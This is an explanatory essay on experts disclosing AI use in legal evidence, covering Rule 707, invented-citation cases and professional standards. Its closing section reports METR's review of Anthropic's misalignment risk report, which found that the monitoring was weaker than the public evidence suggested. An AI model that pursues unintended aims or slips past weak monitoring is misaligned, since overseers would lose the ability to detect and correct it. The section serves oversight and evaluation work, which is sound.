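At Bond Solon's conference in November, Mrs Justice Smith encouraged experts to start disclosing AI use immediately, and warned that those who didn't could face searching questions about any tool that "directly or even indirectly" influenced their evidence. She also suggested that experts tell their solicitors about any intended use at the start, even if the instructions don't mention AI. The solicitor can then object before the expert enters, for example, a confidential contract into a chatbot.

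Some evidence supports her advice. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use. Experts may therefore lose some credibility by disclosing that they used AI, but they risk losing more by hiding it.

Disclosure doesn't guarantee that a court will accept the evidence. *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case that So describes, involved an independent social worker who used Microsoft Copilot to produce assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge could not give the work considerable weight, having decided that AI had influenced a significant part of it. Such an assessment depends on the social worker's own judgement of people, so a court has good reason to ask how much of it still reflects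 that judgement.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

A committee that advises on evidence rules for US federal courts has been working on a different problem: machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to explain it. This would happen, for example, if the seller's lawyer typed Ostrey's accounts into an AI tool instead of hiring a valuer, and offered the answer to the court.

If a human valuer gave that answer, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply. The lawyer would have to show that the opinion would help the judge or jury, was based on sufficient facts, used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. But Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies, so a party might avoid these tests by leaving the expert out. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four tests to machine output offered without an expert.

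The committee invited comments between August 2025 and February 2026, and received objections from several directions:

- Some people thought the rule premature. The Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, and that the proposal dealt with speculative future needs, according to Proskauer, a law firm. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that courts were already seeing such evidence.
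- Most commenters found the original phrase "machine-generated evidence" too broad. The American Association for Justice feared that it could make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely accept.
- Others worried about cost, because a party might need to hire a technical expert to defend the output of a complex system. A wealthy opponent could also use the rule to cause delay.
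- A speaker at a hearing objected to borrowing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for machines, according to testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).
- The rule might make matters worse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

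The last objection has some force, since a rule on how to offer AI evidence without an expert could seem to encourage parties to do so. The committee's next draft partly addresses this by ordinarily requiring an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that found a low error rate, only in exceptional circumstances. The draft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires a party offering such evidence to give its opponent advance notice.

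In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish this version for comment. It wanted to hear from technical experts first, partly to find out whether courts need a rule at all. LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) gives 15 October as the date of the meeting with those experts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

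Rule 707 would make little difference to most AI-assisted expert reports even if it passed. A valuer who used an LLM for the discount rate and then testified would be an expert witness, so Rule 702 would apply, as it does now. The draft's explanatory note is still useful because it lists questions a judge could ask about any AI tool, including whether anyone has tested it in circumstances like those of the case, whether somebody can reproduce the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it.

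But a judge will ask these questions only if somebody knows that the expert used AI, and Rule 707 wouldn't require a testifying expert to disclose it. Federal civil procedure does require an expert's report to include the facts or data the expert considered. That could cover a chatbot's answer, though an expert who sees the chatbot as a writing aid may not think to list it.

### When an invented citation leads to exclusion

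The best-known US ruling on an expert's AI errors came in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state's attorney general relied on a declaration that a Stanford professor who studies misinformation had drafted with help from GPT-4o. The declaration cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The professor explained that he had left himself notes to add citations, and that the model had apparently generated some in response.

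In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the attorney general file a corrected one, although several of the professor's other sources were real. She objected that he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury without checking it, which had destroyed his credibility with the court. She did not object to his using AI for research. Kennedys' *AI* quotes her remark on the irony that an expert on AI and misinformation had fallen for "the siren call of relying too heavily on AI". In *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, Mosby draws the lesson that experts must verify whatever AI produces.

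Invented citations don't always lead to exclusion, and they did not in the case of another expert, Dr Sawyer. In May 2025, the judge in *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, excluded only part of a declaration that contained a citation error. A data scientist at Anthropic, an AI company, had submitted the declaration, which was about how many records the two sides should sample. Anthropic's lawyers used the company's own model, Claude, to format a citation, and Claude gave a real article the wrong title and authors. The judge struck out the affected part and said the error damaged the credibility of the rest.

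Courts can reach different results because a false citation raises two questions. The first is whether the opinion is still reliable without the source. If the expert also relied on laboratory tests and a dozen real studies, removing one invented study may change very little, and the other side can use the mistake to attack the expert at trial. The second is whether the court can still trust the expert. Judge Provinzino concentrated on trust, so other sources supporting the same points didn't help the attorney general. In *Concord Music*, the article existed, and the mistake affected only one part of the declaration.

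The invented pump study at Ostrey would probably fail on both grounds. It is the only support for the 12% discount rate, so the calculation has a gap without it, and a judge might reasonably wonder what else the valuer didn't read. The wrong formula distorts the valuation far more, but it might not lead to exclusion at all, because it comes from a real textbook and a court could easily treat it as a matter for cross-examination. Courts that exclude evidence therefore punish careless checking more reliably than they remove the most harmful errors.

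### Rules from professional bodies and clients

Most expert reports never reach a court, so their readers depend on whatever the author's profession or contract requires. RICS has gone further than most professional bodies by making its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, mandatory for its members and the firms it regulates when AI has a material impact on their services. The standard took effect in March 2026.

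Before using AI, firms must tell clients in writing when and for what purpose they will use it. The terms of engagement must also explain how far the firm's insurance covers this use, how a client can challenge it or seek redress, and whether the client can opt out. If a client asks, the firm must describe the type of AI system, its limitations and the checks the firm made before choosing it. Surveyors must record in writing whether they consider an output reliable, along with their assumptions and main concerns.

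If RICS regulated the Ostrey valuer, the written record could do more good than the notice to the client. A valuer who has to explain why 12% is reliable might try to open the study. The notice would go to the seller, who has no reason to question a high valuation. Her co-owner and his bank would lose money if the valuation is too high, but neither is the client. A rule designed to protect readers would require the same information in the report.

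According to Simmons & Simmons' *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI*, experts should explain why they chose a particular tool, not just pick the one they know best. They should also keep a written record of the main steps and make sure that AI-assisted evidence is reproducible. An expert who used a commercial LLM may be able to offer only a saved copy of the original answer.

Clients can write their own rules on AI use into a contract. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had published model clauses on suppliers' use of AI before Deloitte delivered its faulty report to the employment department, but such clauses protect an agency only if it includes them in the contract and enforces them. A clause that requires consent only to "the use of AI" might not have helped the department, because a supplier may consider its use of AI for code analysis but overlook its use for footnotes.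 It would be safer to require the supplier to list the tasks for which it uses AI and update the list when it delivers the report.

A client also has to decide what happens if the supplier breaks the clause. The right to withhold the last payment gives the client some compensation but doesn't help the client find the errors. The right to see the prompts, outputs and source documents would help, though the supplier would have to keep those records.

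### What different disclosures allow an opponent to do

Disclosure can only help show someone else where to look for errors, so its value depends on how much it tells them. Suppose the price of Ostrey is in dispute and the seller's valuer makes one of four disclosures.

| What the valuer discloses | What the buyer's lawyers could do with it |
|---|---|
| "I used AI to help prepare this report" | Ask the valuer how, without knowing which claims to doubt |
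| AI suggested the discount rate and summarised the contracts | Check the discount rate and read the contracts first |
| The tasks, plus the exact model and version | Find out whether their own expert used the same model, and look for faults that other users have reported |
| All of this, plus the prompts and the model's answers | See whether the valuer asked for a particular result, and compare the summaries with the contracts |

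The first disclosure will become less useful as more experts use AI, because readers can learn almost nothing about one report from a statement that nearly everyone makes. The disclosure may also do some harm. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates, and about $20 when they earned more for high ones. When they also had to disclose that they benefited from high estimates, they suggested about $24. The people they advised didn't discount the advice nearly enough.

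The advisers in that experiment, which was about money rather than AI, may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. A valuer who has declared AI use could similarly feel that the reader is now responsible for checking.

Naming the model matters most when both sides have used the same one. Suppose 60% of valuers use AI and half of those users choose the same popular model. If opposing valuers choose their tools independently, both will have used AI in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of disputes, and both will have used the popular model in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their reports disclosed only that AI was used, a judge would get the same warning in all 36% and couldn't tell in which quarter of them both valuers had used the popular model. With the model named in each report, the judge could tell immediately.

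The judge would then have a reason to question a point that both experts accept. If both valuers disclosed that they had used the same model for the discount rate, the judge could ask them to support the 12% with a source that neither found through AI.

Experts need to name the underlying model, not just the product, for a court to see whether two of them used the same one. Deloitte's MyAssist ran partly on GPT-4o, which ChatGPT also offered at the time. If one expert declared MyAssist and the other ChatGPT, the court could miss that the same model might have answered both. Kim and colleagues found that different models can also share errors, so a court can't rule out shared errors just because the experts named different models.

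Prompts reveal still more, as the 3M case showed. They can also show that a tool is unreliable, even when nobody tried to influence its answer. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute decided in 2024, an expert had used Copilot to check his calculation of what an investment should have earned. He couldn't remember his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The judge typed a similar question into Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers, from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. The differences were small, but the judge had good reason to doubt a calculation that nobody could repeat. He held that lawyers should disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so the court can decide whether to admit it.

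Requiring experts to disclose every prompt in every case would go too far. The records can run to hundreds of pages and may contain confidential documents, and experts might stop using AI to challenge their own opinions if they knew a hostile lawyer would read the result. A reasonable compromise would be for the report to name the exact model and the tasks it was used for, and for the expert to keep the prompts in case the court asks for them. Naming the model and tasks would take only a few lines, so the proposal to name tools only in exceptional cases is hard to justify by the effort involved.

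### Reviewers with access to unpublished evidence

Even when an author fully discloses AI use, an outsider sees only the evidence the author chose, though some reviewers see more. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the section on misalignment in a risk report by Anthropic. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

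METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, but it didn't accept Anthropic's reasons for it. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

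An ordinary review ends when somebody agrees to sign, so reviewers can easily overlook the distinction between the conclusion and its grounds. Here the grounds affect how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the conclusion may fail as soon as a more capable model arrives. It might hold for longer if the risk is low because of good safeguards.

The public can't examine the withheld examples, so readers have to trust METR's account of them. A reviewer who needs confidential material also depends on the company to provide it. But readers who saw only the public version would have had a more favourable impression of the monitoring.

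A lender could ask for something similar without a change in the law. Before lending against the Ostrey valuation, the bank could choose a valuer who agrees to confidentiality and require the firm to show that valuer its working file, including the AI records and the main contracts. The valuer could then tell the bank whether the evidence in the file supports the £10 million, not just whether the figure looks normal for a pump company.
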